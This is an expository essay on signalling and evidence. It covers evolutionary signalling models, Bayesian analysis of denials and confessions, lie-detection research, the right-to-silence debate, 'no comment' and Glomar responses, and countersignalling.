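The intuitive criterion assumes that receivers think carefully about signals they have never seen. Evolutionary models assume much less. They start with a large population in which people follow different strategies, and show where it ends up as the more successful strategies spread.

In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied learning in Spence's game with equal numbers of high- and low-ability workers. Workers either never got an education, got it only if they had high ability, or always got it. Employers either ignored education or took it as proof of ability. Wagner tried two ways of learning, one in which people copy those who are doing better and one in which a few people at a time switch to the best reply to everyone else's behaviour.

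When education was costly enough to separate the types, populations ended up either separating or pooling without education, and often only a small share of starting points led to separation. Pooling is hard to leave because workers gain nothing from education while employers ignore it, and employers gain nothing by paying attention to education while few workers get it.

When education cost too little to separate the types, many populations reached partial pooling instead. Under best replies, about 94% of starting points led to partial pooling when education cost the low type 0.1, and 69% did when it cost 0.5. Under copying, populations circled around the partial-pooling mixture without settling. Wagner then offered workers both a low-cost signal and one that cost just enough to separate them. At every cost Wagner tried for the cheaper signal, more starting points led to partial pooling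 than to separation.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, found the same pattern in a model of begging that biologists often use to illustrate the handicap principle. A chick is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal of need, and its parent decides whether to feed it. Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random sets of costs and benefits and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the games, full honesty with a costly signal hardly ever evolved. When chicks had both a low-cost and a high-cost signal, partial pooling was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games. Separation was more likely only when the high-cost signal still cost little and the low-cost one cost almost nothing.

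These results depend on where populations start, and random starting points may be a poor guide to real markets, whose members already have customs and expectations. Kane and Zollman's simulations also leave out mutation, chance variation, and honest signals that cost nothing because receivers punish false ones. A different learning model by the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson supports Zeng's rule in the two-type version of Spence's game. Zeng reports that the outcomes their process keeps returning to always include the one that is best for the high type, but may not include separation.

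Partial pooling may also be more common in nature than it seems, because in field data it can look like separation with some errors. Kane and Zollman point out that researchers could test for the difference, because in partial pooling senders of the same type differ in whether they signal, and receivers differ in whether they respond.

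## What a bare denial tells you

In June 1963 Mandy Rice-Davies, a model, gave evidence in court against Stephen Ward, an osteopath charged with living off immoral earnings. The case grew out of the Profumo affair, in which John Profumo, the war minister, told the House of Commons in March that he had not had an affair with Rice-Davies's friend Christine Keeler, then admitted the affair and resigned. Ward's lawyer told Rice-Davies that Lord Astor, a Conservative peer, denied having had an affair with her. According to The Independent, she replied, "He would, wouldn't he?"

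Without calling Astor a liar, Mandy Rice-Davies pointed out that he would have denied the affair whether or not it had happened. Guilty and innocent types would both deny it, so the likelihood ratio of a denial is close to 1.

Her remark doesn't make Astor more likely to be guilty either. A listener who sets his denial aside still has to weigh the other evidence, including Rice-Davies's own account. She had been in Holloway prison until she agreed to testify against Ward, so the listener can also ask how likely she was to give that account if it were false.

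### How far a denial should move a belief

A bare denial gives no details and puts nothing at stake. Innocent and guilty people both tend to make one, for the same reason that both types of trustee give a free assurance. Still, a few guilty people confess, and a few innocent people don't deny the accusation, perhaps because they are confused, frightened or protecting somebody.

Suppose an investigator thinks that a person accused of theft is 30% likely to be guilty, and that 98% of innocent people and 90% of guilty people deny such an accusation. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such people.

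| | Deny | Don't deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Innocent | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Total | 956 | 44 | 1,000 |
| Share who are guilty | 28% | 68% | 30% |

A denial lowers the probability of guilt by less than two percentage points, because an innocent person is only 1.09 times as likely to deny as a guilty one. A failure to deny raises it by 38 points, because a guilty person is five times as likely not to deny as an innocent one.

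The two results must average back to the prior. The investigator hears a denial with a probability of 0.956 and no denial with a probability of 0.044, and

0.956 × 28.2% + 0.044 × 68.2% = 30%.

A denial slightly lowers the investigator's estimate of guilt, and a confession, which is much rarer, raises it a lot, so the two changes cancel out on average. The investigator already expected a denial, so they learn very little from it.

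This average is also a useful check on reasoning. If an investigator would become more suspicious whether the suspect denied or admitted it, the investigator should have been more suspicious before asking.

The 68% is much less secure than the 28%, because it depends on only 14 innocent people who fail to deny. If 5% of innocent people failed to deny instead of 2%, the probability of guilt after a failure to deny would drop to 46%, while the probability after a denial would rise only to 29%. If 10% failed to deny, they would do so as often as the guilty, and the investigator would learn nothing from a denial or from its absence.

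Some innocent people stop denying under pressure and confess. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) report in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* that 13% of the wrongfully convicted people in an American registry of more than 3,600 exonerations had confessed. False confessions contributed to nearly 30% of the cases in which DNA evidence later cleared the convicted person. These are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they don't measure how often innocent suspects confess.

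A laboratory experiment they describe comes closer to measuring this. The experimenters accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. None had pressed it, but 48% signed a confession, and 94% signed when another person claimed to have seen them press it. Admitting to a computer crash is much less serious than admitting to a crime, though later experimenters found the same effect when confessing carried a financial cost. An investigator who has worn a suspect down should therefore not apply the 68% figure.

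### "He denied it, so he is innocent"

In the table, 270 of the 956 people who deny the theft, or 28%, are guilty. Even if every innocent person denied it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.9, or 1.11, and the probability of guilt would still be 28%.

How much a denial should lower your suspicion depends on what share of guilty people would also deny. A denial can reduce the probability of guilt from 30% to 5% only if no more than about one guilty person in eight would make it.

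Repeated denials add little, because someone who has denied an accusation once will almost certainly deny it again. An investigator who treated ten denials as independent evidence would lower the probability of guilt to 15%. If everybody who denies the theft once goes on denying it, the correct figure is still 28%.

### "He denied it, so there must be something in it"

A denial is evidence of guilt only if guilty people deny more often than innocent ones. After a direct accusation the difference can hardly be large, since nearly all innocent people deny. Suppose every guilty person denied the theft, along with 98% of innocent people. A denial would then raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 30.4%.

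A denial that nobody asked for can be evidence of guilt. Suppose one of an office's 20 staff has taken money from the cash box, and so far only the manager has noticed. At lunch, somebody remarks that they never go near the cash box. If one thief in ten would say this but only one innocent person in 500 would, the remark raises the probability that this person is the thief from 5% to 72%. Once everybody knows about the theft, innocent people may say it too, because they fear being suspected. If they say it as often as thieves do, the remark leaves the probability at 5%.

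A suspect may also deny something nobody has alleged. If the police ask a man where he was on Tuesday and he answers that he never touched the car, he has shown that he knows a car is involved. His knowledge is the evidence, and it would count just as much if he had mentioned the car without denying anything. Before relying on it, the police would have to rule out other ways he could have learned about the car, such as gossip, a news report or an earlier question.

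A denial often seems incriminating because it is how people learn of the accusation. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 club treasurers steal from their clubs. Somebody publicly accuses 20 of the thieves and 50 of the honest treasurers, and 18 of those thieves and 49 of those honest treasurers deny it. A reader who first learns of the accusation from a headline about one treasurer's denial should raise the probability that this treasurer is a thief from 1% to 27%, since 18 of the 67 who deny it are thieves. A reader who already knew about the accusation should lower the probability slightly, from 29% to 27%.

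The first reader becomes suspicious because of the accusation rather than the denial, but the treasurer spread the accusation by denying it. This problem is worse for officials, because newspapers feel obliged to print a senior figure's denial, which may reach many people who had never heard the rumour.

Psychologists have found that rumours can affect people who don't believe them. A hint of wrongdoing worsens people's impression of its target, though less than a direct accusation does, and it still has some effect when the source has little credibility. Bayes' rule can explain why the first reader becomes suspicious, but it can't justify changing your opinion of somebody because of a story you consider worthless. The usual advice is to have a credible person issue the denial, which is sensible but not always possible, especially when the rumour is about the person whose word people would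 normally trust.

### "I could tell from how he denied it"

A listener may accept that the words of a denial carry little information and rely on the speaker's face or voice instead. If guilty people looked or sounded different from innocent people when they denied things, the manner of a denial would have its own likelihood ratio.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies but also mistook 39% of the truths for lies, so a liar was only 1.2 times as likely as a truthful person to be judged to be lying.

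Some methods are more accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) say that structured methods, which include scoring a statement for features such as detail, are around 70% accurate. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which 3,653 computer models trained to spot lies from their wording were right 74.4% of the time on average. The table applies these figures to a suspect who has denied the theft and is now 28% likely to be guilty. The last two rows assume that the method is equally accurate for lies and truths.

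| Method of judging | Probability of guilt if the verdict is "lying" | Probability of guilt if the verdict is "truthful" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided impression | 32% | 25% |
| Structured method | 48% | 14% |
| Computer model | 53% | 12% |

The better methods can't do much with a bare denial such as "I didn't do it", however, because the judge or computer needs an account to score. The statements that Loconte and colleagues used, about events such as operations and car accidents, averaged 127 to 169 words, depending on the subject. They also note that computer models do less well on subjects they weren't trained on.

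*I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999) is the most direct test of denials. Kassin and Fong had 16 people either commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or do something similar but innocent. All had an incentive to deny involvement under questioning. Forty students then watched recordings of the interrogations. Half had first learned the verbal and visual cues that the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in the United States, treats as signs of lying. The students could not generally tell true denials from false ones. The trained students were less accurate than the others, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments.

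Results from students who took a short course may not apply to experienced detectives. Kassin (2005), in *On the Psychology of Confessions*, describes a later experiment in which police officers from the United States and Canada watched the same recordings. They also did no better than chance, but they were more inclined than students to think that suspects were lying, and more confident about it. Officers with more experience or special training were more inclined to see lies but no more accurate. Accusing more people of lying doesn't raise the likelihood ratio if the extra accusations fall equally on the guilty and the innocent.

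In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) tested whether police are simply suspicious of whatever people tell them. They recorded prisoners confessing to crimes they had committed and to crimes they hadn't. Students judged 59% of the confessions correctly and police investigators 48%. General suspicion would have led the investigators to doubt the confessions, but they believed 67% of the false ones, compared with 46% among the students. Police investigators thus tended to disbelieve denials and believe confessions, which suggests a bias towards guilt. The averaging check exposes this mistake, because the investigators' suspicion rises whichever way the suspect answers.

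The prisoners in this experiment made up their false confessions on request, so false confessions made under pressure may look different. When the experimenters told a second group that half of the confessions were false, the investigators' bias disappeared, but this did not improve their accuracy or lower their confidence.

Two cases that Kassin describes show how both visible emotion and a lack of it can mislead detectives. Detectives in Florida suspected a man named Tom Sawyer of murder because he flushed and seemed embarrassed when they first interviewed him. They didn't know that he had an anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat. He confessed after 16 hours of interrogation, but a judge threw out the confession and prosecutors dropped the charges. In another case, detectives suspected 14-year-old Michael Crowe of killing his sister because he seemed to show too little emotion.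 He also confessed, and prosecutors dropped the charges after investigators found her blood on the clothes of a drifter who had been in the area.

Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are strongly motivated to be believed. They suggest that observers expect a liar to be anxious and ashamed, and that a truthful person with a lot to lose can look that way too. An innocent suspect facing a long prison sentence has more reason to be anxious than someone lying about a trivial matter.

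A questioner can also cause a suspect's defensiveness. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which interrogators who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more incriminating questions and tried harder to get a confession. This made suspects sound defensive, and people who later heard the recordings thought them guilty even when they were innocent. An interrogator who then cites the defensiveness as evidence of guilt is treating an effect of their own suspicion as new support for it.

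People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested these two explanations against each other and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. The second explanation has a good deal of support. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) describes an earlier review of 158 possible signs of lying, which found that nearly three-quarters were unrelated to lying and most of the others were only weakly related.

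Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people to judge true and invented stories about bad experiences. Some saw a video, some heard the sound alone and some read a transcript. Participants judged truths more accurately than lies, but the format made no significant difference. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick had found that people judged confessions more accurately from sound alone than from video. Neither result suggests that seeing the speaker helps, though it may do harm.

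In the lying games in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, players caught 36% of the lies and wrongly suspected 15% of the truths, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Those who did better paid more attention to how improbable a claim was, but players in general gave this too little weight and were too influenced by whether they themselves had been lying. An investigator judging a denial could similarly consider the prior probability of the alleged act.

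People may not use a better judge even when they have one. Loconte and colleagues cite an experiment in which a computer model was 69% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. In their own experiment, 373 people judged statements alongside the verdicts of a fictitious AI model. The higher the model's confidence, the further people departed from its verdict, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. This was partly because they overestimated their own ability to detect lies.

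### When the guilty have a reason to admit it

Lord Astor had little to gain from admitting an affair. When guilty people do gain from admitting what they did, fewer of them deny it, so a denial is better evidence of innocence.

Suppose a company finds money missing. A thief who denies the theft loses 10 if the company later finds out, while one who confesses loses less, such as a month's pay. A thief who thinks the chance of being found out is *x* expects to lose 10*x* by denying, so if confessing means losing 6, the thief denies when *x* is below 0.6. Suppose also that thieves' estimates of *x* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prior is still 30%, and 98% of innocent employees deny.

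| Loss from owning up | Thieves who deny | Probability of guilt after a denial | Probability of guilt after no denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 28% | 68% |
| 6 | 60% | 21% | 90% |
| 3 | 30% | 12% | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 95% |

The top row repeats the figures from the earlier example. In the bottom row, the same bare denial reduces the probability of guilt from 30% to 4%, because nine in ten thieves would rather take the lenient treatment.

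Leniency can also tempt innocent people to own up. An innocent employee who sees more than a one in ten chance of being wrongly blamed expects to lose less by owning up, for a loss of 1. If a tenth of innocent employees did this, the probability that someone who didn't deny it was guilty would fall from 95% to 79%, while a denial would remain strong evidence of innocence. A very generous offer therefore makes admissions less reliable, even though it makes denials more reliable.

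Expecting to be found out works the same way. Suppose owning up costs 6, and the company announces that it will have camera footage of the cash box tomorrow. If thieves now put their chance of being found out between 50% and 100%, only a fifth of them will deny the theft, and a denial lowers the probability of guilt to 8% instead of 21%.

If a company with no footage claims to have some, it may persuade some innocent people to stop denying, even though the bluff ought to worry only thieves. Kassin and colleagues describe experiments in which innocent people became more likely to confess to crashing a computer when the experimenters claimed to have a record of their keystrokes. The participants seem to have thought that the record would clear them later, so they could safely confess now.

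Sometimes a guilty person wants the listener to know the truth. A patient who has taken drugs has good reason to tell an anaesthetist before an operation, because the wrong dose could be dangerous. If nine in ten drug users would admit it, a denial is as informative as in the bottom row of the table. If the patient's employer were in the room, fewer users would admit it, and a denial would be much less informative.

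Some guilty people admit the truth because they dislike lying. In Kawagoe and Takizawa's experiment, just under a third of the senders with a reason to lie did not. If the same share of thieves refused to lie, a denial would lower the probability of guilt from 30% to 23%. But people who are willing to steal may be less troubled by lying than student volunteers. Bond and DePaulo also write that people seldom think of their own false statements as lies and find them easy to excuse. The probability of guilt after a denial is therefore probably closer to 28%.

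## Silence, and what it does for those who deny

A lenient offer makes denials more informative because some thieves then confess instead of lying. A guilty person who won't confess can also avoid lying by saying nothing. In the United States, a jury may not treat a suspect's silence under police questioning as evidence of guilt. Since the Supreme Court decided *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1966, the police have had to tell suspects in custody about their right to remain silent before questioning them.

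The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the right to silence could help only the guilty, because innocent suspects want to explain themselves and will do so whether or not they have the right. Later defenders mostly accepted his argument and justified the right by appealing to privacy, dignity or fairness.

Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, agree that innocent suspects rarely stay silent, but they reject Bentham's conclusion because people can gain from a right they never use. For example, a non-smoker who enjoys the smell of other people's cigarettes would lose from a smoking ban.

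Suppose the police question 50 innocent and 50 guilty suspects, and all 100 deny the crime. Half of the denials are false, so a denial leaves the probability of guilt at 50%. Now suppose that silence can't count against anyone, and 40 of the guilty suspects choose it. Only 10 of the remaining 60 denials are false, so a suspect who denies the crime is about 17% likely to be guilty. The innocent suspects say what they said before, but a jury now has more reason to believe them.

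### A suspect, a witness and a jury

Seidmann and Stein use a model with a suspect, a witness and a jury to ask whether guilty suspects would choose silence. The witness has met the suspect once and always tells the truth, but can't always tell whether the meeting was at the scene of the crime or on some innocent occasion. The suspect can confess in return for a slightly shorter sentence, claim an innocent meeting, or stay silent. A guilty suspect has to choose before knowing what the witness will report, and the jury will convict if the report contradicts the suspect's claim.

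In their numerical example there are three innocent occasions, say a café, a bus and a park. If the suspect is guilty, the witness reports "the café or the crime" 5 times in 12, and otherwise reports "the bus or the crime" or "the park or the crime" equally often. If the suspect is innocent, the witness either clears the suspect or is unsure between the crime and the true occasion. The jury considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so it convicts when the probability of guilt is above 90%.

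Suppose 2,400 of 3,200 suspects are guilty. Of the 800 who are innocent, 200 met the witness in the café, 300 on the bus and 300 in the park.

If silence counts against suspects, the guilty ones lie, and the café is their best guess. But if all 2,400 claimed the café, they would outnumber the innocent suspects who say the same by 12 to 1. The probability of guilt would be 92%, and the jury would convict everyone who claimed the café unless the witness could clear them. In equilibrium, 1,800 guilty suspects claim the café, 300 the bus and 300 the park. Suspects who claim the café but can't be cleared by the witness are then exactly 90% likely to be guilty. The jury is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and acquits 70%.

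If the jury must ignore silence, every guilty suspect stays silent, and the jury can use only the witness's report. "The café or the crime" still means a 92% probability of guilt, so the jury convicts 1,000 of them. The other two reports mean 89%, so it acquits 1,400. The jury acquits everyone who speaks, because only innocent suspects do.

| | Silence counts against the suspect | The jury must ignore silence |
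|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects convicted | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| Guilty suspects acquitted | 700 | 1,400 |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 25 | 0 |

The right to silence saves 25 innocent people from conviction, so Bentham was wrong to say that it can't help them. But it also frees 700 more guilty people, or 28 for each innocent person saved, which is too many for a jury that considers convicting one innocent person as bad as acquitting nine guilty ones. Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that the right does society more harm than good in this model, but they describe another version, with serious and minor offenders, in which it brings a net benefit. Serious offenders stay silent, so juries can believe minor offenders who confess and innocent suspects who deny. Without the right, both kinds of offender deny.

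### How strong the evidence must be

The right protects innocent suspects only when the other evidence is of intermediate strength. The limits below come from the same example.

| Probability of guilt before the witness reports | What the right does for guilty suspects | What it does for innocent suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 69% | Raises their chance of acquittal from 42% to 100% | Nothing, because the jury acquits them anyway |
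| 69% to 77% | Raises their chance of acquittal from 29% to 58% | Removes a 12.5% risk of conviction for those who met the witness in the café |
| Above 77% | Nothing, because the jury would convict them if they stayed silent | Nothing, and the jury still convicts some of them |

Bentham's conclusion therefore holds for weak cases. The intermediate range is only eight percentage points wide here, but its width depends on what we assume about the witness.

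The standard of proof determines where the range lies. If the jury convicted whenever guilt was more likely than not, the range would run from 20% to 27%, and a suspect who was 75% likely to be guilty would gain nothing from silence. If the jury had to be 99% sure, the range would run from 96% to 97%, and the standard itself would protect most innocent suspects. Seidmann and Stein therefore make their argument for legal systems that require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under that standard, a silent suspect may escape because some doubt remains, but a lie can give the jury new evidence of guilt. They leave open whether society would do better with a higher standard and no right to silence.

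Their theory also offers a reason why American law lets suspects refuse to answer questions but not to take a breath test. A drunk driver can't pass as sober by lying in a breath test, so a compulsory test doesn't make innocent drivers less believable.

### What happened when the rules changed

Researchers can't easily count wrongful convictions, so Seidmann and Stein drew two predictions that are easier to test. A right to silence should reduce convictions, and the guilty suspects who use it should be those who would otherwise have lied rather than confessed.

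On convictions, they cite a study by Paul Cassell and Richard Fowles, who found that American police cleared significantly fewer serious crimes after the *Miranda* decision. But clearing a crime isn't the same as securing a conviction, and comparing the years before and after 1966 also picks up other changes in crime and policing.

The evidence on confessions is no firmer. Cassell estimated that *Miranda* reduced them by 16%, while Stephen Schulhofer concluded from the same early studies that the fall was at most 4%. Seidmann and Stein consider these data too unreliable to settle the matter, partly because the Supreme Court gave no warning of its decision and researchers began collecting data only afterwards.

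A better test comes from England, where a 1994 law allowed courts to draw adverse inferences from a suspect's silence in some circumstances. Government-funded researchers had already studied the questioning of 1,785 suspects at eight police stations, and other researchers later studied 1,227 suspects at the same stations, using the same categories.

| | Before the 1994 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
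| Suspects who answered no questions | 10% | 6% |
| Suspects who refused some questions | 13% | 10% |
| Suspects who confessed | – | No significant change |

As Seidmann and Stein predicted, suspects stayed silent less often after the law changed but did not confess more often. Some officers said suspects were giving them more "flannel", British slang for evasive talk. Lawyers had typically advised silence but now advised clients to give an account that would clear them. Silence had been growing more common in the early 1990s, as more suspects had lawyers, so the law seems to have reversed the trend.

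Even so, the comparison doesn't control for other changes, and the researchers couldn't tell which of the new accounts were lies. The figures support the claim that the rule affects whether suspects talk, but they don't show whether juries believed innocent suspects less.

Singapore also restricted the right to silence, and confessions fell while denials rose. This fits the version of the model that includes minor offenders, who have less reason to confess when juries won't believe them.

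### Most suspects talk

Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, objects that the theory describes few real suspects. Between 80% and 90% of suspects in American studies talked to the police. In one study of 173 suspects, about 12% claimed their rights, 42% incriminated themselves and 46% denied guilt or said nothing incriminating. Seidmann and Stein had explained the rarity of silence by saying that people commonly underestimate the remote risk that the police will disprove a lie. Bibas replies that they can't base a theory on rational suspects and then treat most suspects as irrational, especially as many have been through the system before.

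Experience does make some difference in the direction Seidmann and Stein would expect. Among suspects with felony records, 30% claimed their rights, compared with 8% of those with no record. But 70% of the experienced suspects still talked.

Bibas thinks they had good reasons. Only about 6% of felony defendants go to trial, and the ban on adverse inferences binds juries, not the police. Detectives who take silence as a sign of guilt will search harder for evidence, whereas a believable lie may end their interest. Suspects who expect a conviction can do better by confessing early. A drug courier who immediately agrees to complete a delivery under police surveillance may get a much shorter sentence, but the chance may be gone by the next day.

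The rarity of trials weakens the theory less than Bibas suggests, because the terms of a plea bargain depend partly on what a jury would probably decide. A rule that improves a silent suspect's chances at trial could therefore also improve the bargain, but only where the prosecution's case was otherwise in doubt.

Both sides cite the finding that none of the 173 suspects became committed to an alibi that the police could show to be false. Seidmann and Stein take this to mean that the right to silence discourages lying. Bibas takes it to mean that lying is safe, since the police can hardly disprove "I didn't do it" without proving the crime itself. The finding fits either explanation, because nobody knows how many of the 173 were lying.

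The study allows a rough estimate of how much silence could help. Suppose half of the 46 denials in every 100 interviews are false. If all 12 silent suspects were guilty and would otherwise have lied, 35 of 58 denials would be false without the right to silence, or 60% instead of 50%. If only four in ten of them would have spoken, as with the suspects in England who had answered no questions, the figure would be 55%. In either case the right would help innocent suspects a little, but much less than in the opening example, where the share of false denials fell from 50% to 17%.

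### Whether jurors can ignore silence

A juror who trusts denials more because guilty suspects stay silent should also be more suspicious of silence. In the group of 100, all 40 silent suspects are guilty. Under the right to silence, jurors are supposed to treat those 40 as if they were 50% likely to be guilty, while still trusting the other 60 more because they spoke. If jurors also counted silence as evidence of guilt, it would amount to a confession, and the guilty would go back to lying.

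Bibas makes a similar point and adds that nobody tells jurors to trust denials. A search of standard jury instructions found none that do, and some tell jurors to consider a defendant's interest in the outcome. Seidmann and Stein assume that juries either don't learn of a suspect's silence at the police station or ignore it. They argue that the formal rule must make a difference, because otherwise suspects' behaviour in England would not have changed. That change is fair evidence of what suspects and their lawyers expect, but weaker evidence of how jurors reason.

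Stein (2008), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, defended the theory against its critics on empirical and methodological grounds. Stein explains that the right protects innocent suspects who can't support a true account with verifiable evidence, and argues that no other theory explains the American case law as coherently. However, a theory may explain what judges have decided without describing how suspects behave.

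### Innocent people who say nothing

In Seidmann and Stein's model, the witness never contradicts an innocent suspect. Real evidence sometimes does, because people misremember where they were or tell a true story badly. Leshem (2009) models this possibility in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*.

The jury in Leshem's model can see two kinds of evidence. One bears directly on the crime, such as eyewitness testimony, and the jury sees it whether or not the suspect speaks. The other confirms or contradicts the suspect's statement, so a silent suspect avoids it. Both are more likely to count against a guilty suspect than an innocent one, but either can be wrong.

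Suppose an innocent woman with a poor memory for dates faces a 30% chance that the evidence will contradict her account, and a 10% chance that an eyewitness will wrongly identify her. If the jury convicts suspects whose accounts the evidence contradicts and acquits those whose accounts hold up, speaking carries a 30% risk of conviction. If the right to silence requires the jury to ignore her silence, staying silent carries a 10% risk. Without that right, the jury might convict her for staying silent even if no eyewitness identified her.

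Leshem also finds that some innocent suspects stay silent even when silence counts against them. This may explain why the English law didn't make everybody talk, though the law's limited scope may be another reason. In Leshem's model, the right still draws guilty suspects away from lying, which confirms Seidmann and Stein's indirect benefit. When some innocent suspects stay silent, the ban on adverse inferences is also easier to respect. If ten of the 50 innocent suspects in the opening example stayed silent along with the 40 guilty ones, 80% of silent suspects would be guilty instead of all of them, and 20% of those who denied the crime would be guilty.

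Leshem agrees with Seidmann and Stein's basic model that silence is informative. If a jury weighs errors as society does, making it ignore silence therefore can't improve its decisions on average. Anyone who defends the right to silence on Leshem's grounds must give more weight to protecting the innocent than the jury does.

### Neither confirm nor deny

A right to silence helps honest people by leading guilty ones to stay silent instead of making denials. Organisations with secrets often use silence for the opposite purpose, staying silent whether or not they have something to hide so that outsiders can't tell the difference.

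Suppose reporters ask a company about 100 merger rumours, and 20 of them are true. The company won't confirm a merger before it is ready and won't risk a lie, so it answers "no comment" to all 20. How much reporters can infer from that answer depends on what the company says about the other 80.

| False rumours that get "no comment" | All rumours that get "no comment" | Share of these that are true |
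|---|---|---|
| None of 80 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 of 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 of 80 | 60 | 33% |
| All 80 | 100 | 20% |

If a company denies every false rumour, saying "no comment" effectively confirms a rumour. Refusing to comment conceals the true rumours only if the company also refuses when it has nothing to hide. If it never comments on rumours, its refusal doesn't change the probability that a particular one is true.

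A policy of never commenting on rumours is hard to keep because denying a false one is easy and useful. Suppose a merger would add $10 to the share price. If the company never comments, each rumour adds about $2 to the price, and investors who buy on a false one lose money. A truthful denial would prevent that loss, but each denial makes the company's remaining refusals to comment more revealing. The company does better with a fixed rule than with a decision each time, like a liquor store owner who wants staff to check every identity card. It also has to adopt the rule before it has a secret, since a company known for its denials gives itself away the first time it declines to comment.

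The US Supreme Court discussed this problem in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was in talks with Combustion Engineering, and the two agreed to merge in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The court noted that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" is generally "the functional equivalent of silence". Some had objected that "no comment" would be as good as an admission. The court replied that this may be true if companies truthfully deny rumours when there are no talks and decline to comment when there are, but that they could adopt other policies.

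The best-known government refusal to answer concerns the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested records of the agency's efforts to persuade news organisations not to report the story. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, a reply that Americans still call a "Glomar response". If an agency said "we have no records" whenever that was true and "the records are secret" otherwise, each answer would reveal whether it had been involved.

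Newspapers had already reported the ship's mission, so few readers can have thought the CIA was uninvolved. Refusing all such questions in the same way can avoid giving people new information, but it doesn't change what they already know.

The British chancellor, James Callaghan, had no such policy to rely on in November 1967, when newspapers were reporting that foreign banks would lend Britain a billion dollars to support the pound. On 16 November, the day the Cabinet decided to devalue, an MP asked him about the loan in the House of Commons. A confirmation would have been false, and a denial would have suggested that devaluation was coming, so Callaghan gave neither. Traders sold sterling heavily, and two days later the government cut the pound's value from $2.80 to $2.40.

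A chancellor who had secured the loan would usually have wanted to announce it. Suppose he would have avoided the question one time in five, perhaps because the details were unsettled, and that a chancellor without a loan would always have avoided it. A trader who had thought the loan as likely as not should then have put the chance that there was none at 83% once the chancellor avoided the question. Avoiding the question would have protected Callaghan's secret only if earlier chancellors had regularly declined to discuss loans they did have.

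### When the strongest don't defend themselves

Some people decline to answer an accusation because they think they don't need to. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998), in *Too Cool for School*, call this kind of behaviour *countersignalling*. People of middling quality send a signal to distinguish themselves from the worst, and the best distinguish themselves from the middle by not sending it.

Their example is a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades. There are equal numbers of low, medium and high types, worth 100, 600 and 900 to the employer. Medium and high types have good grades and can mention them for free. A low type would have to lie, which costs 600 on average because the employer checks. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who always recommends high types, never recommends low types and recommends half of the medium ones.

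Suppose the employer believes that only medium types mention their grades. An applicant who mentions them then gets 600, and one who doesn't gets 900 with a good recommendation and 100 with a bad one. High types keep quiet and get 900. A medium type who kept quiet would get 900 or 100 with equal probability, an average of 500, so mentioning the grades is better. A low type who lied would gain 500 in pay at a cost of 600. Each type is therefore doing the best it can, and the employer's belief is correct.

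High types can keep quiet without losing out only because the employer also sees a recommendation. Without it, applicants who said nothing would be an even mixture of high and low types, worth 500 on average, and a high type would do better to mention the grades. The recommendation needn't be perfectly accurate. If a quarter of high types got bad recommendations and a quarter of low types got good ones, a high type would average 600 whether or not they mentioned the grades, so the equilibrium would just hold.

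Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in two laboratory games with three types of sender. The games differed only in that receivers in one also had some independent information about the sender. Play was almost the same in both at first. With experience, high types often stopped signalling in the game with independent information, while almost none did in the other.

"Too Cool for School? Signalling and Countersignalling" suggests that people of average reputation rebut accusations for the same reason that people of medium ability mention their grades, and that highly respected people may think it beneath them to reply. The comparison works for a rebuttal that a guilty person couldn't easily produce, such as a set of audited accounts, but not for a bare denial. It also depends on the audience. Colleagues who have known a treasurer for 20 years may read silence as confidence, but a stranger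 who reads about the accusation in a newspaper can't tell a confident treasurer from a guilty one.

Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, explain more generally why the best types may signal less. In their leading example, each person takes a test that better types are more likely to pass. Those who pass earn the same whatever others think of them, so reputation matters only to those who fail. Suppose a certificate would improve the prospects of those who fail by 100.

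| Type | Chance of passing | Average gain from the certificate | Cost of the certificate | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10 | 20 | No |
| Medium | 50% | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Low | 10% | 90 | 100 | No |

The high type can get the certificate most easily, as in Spence's model, but has the least use for it. Chen and colleagues show that with many types, signalling rises with quality up to a point. Beyond that, better types pair with somewhat weaker ones, and the two types in each pair send the same signal.

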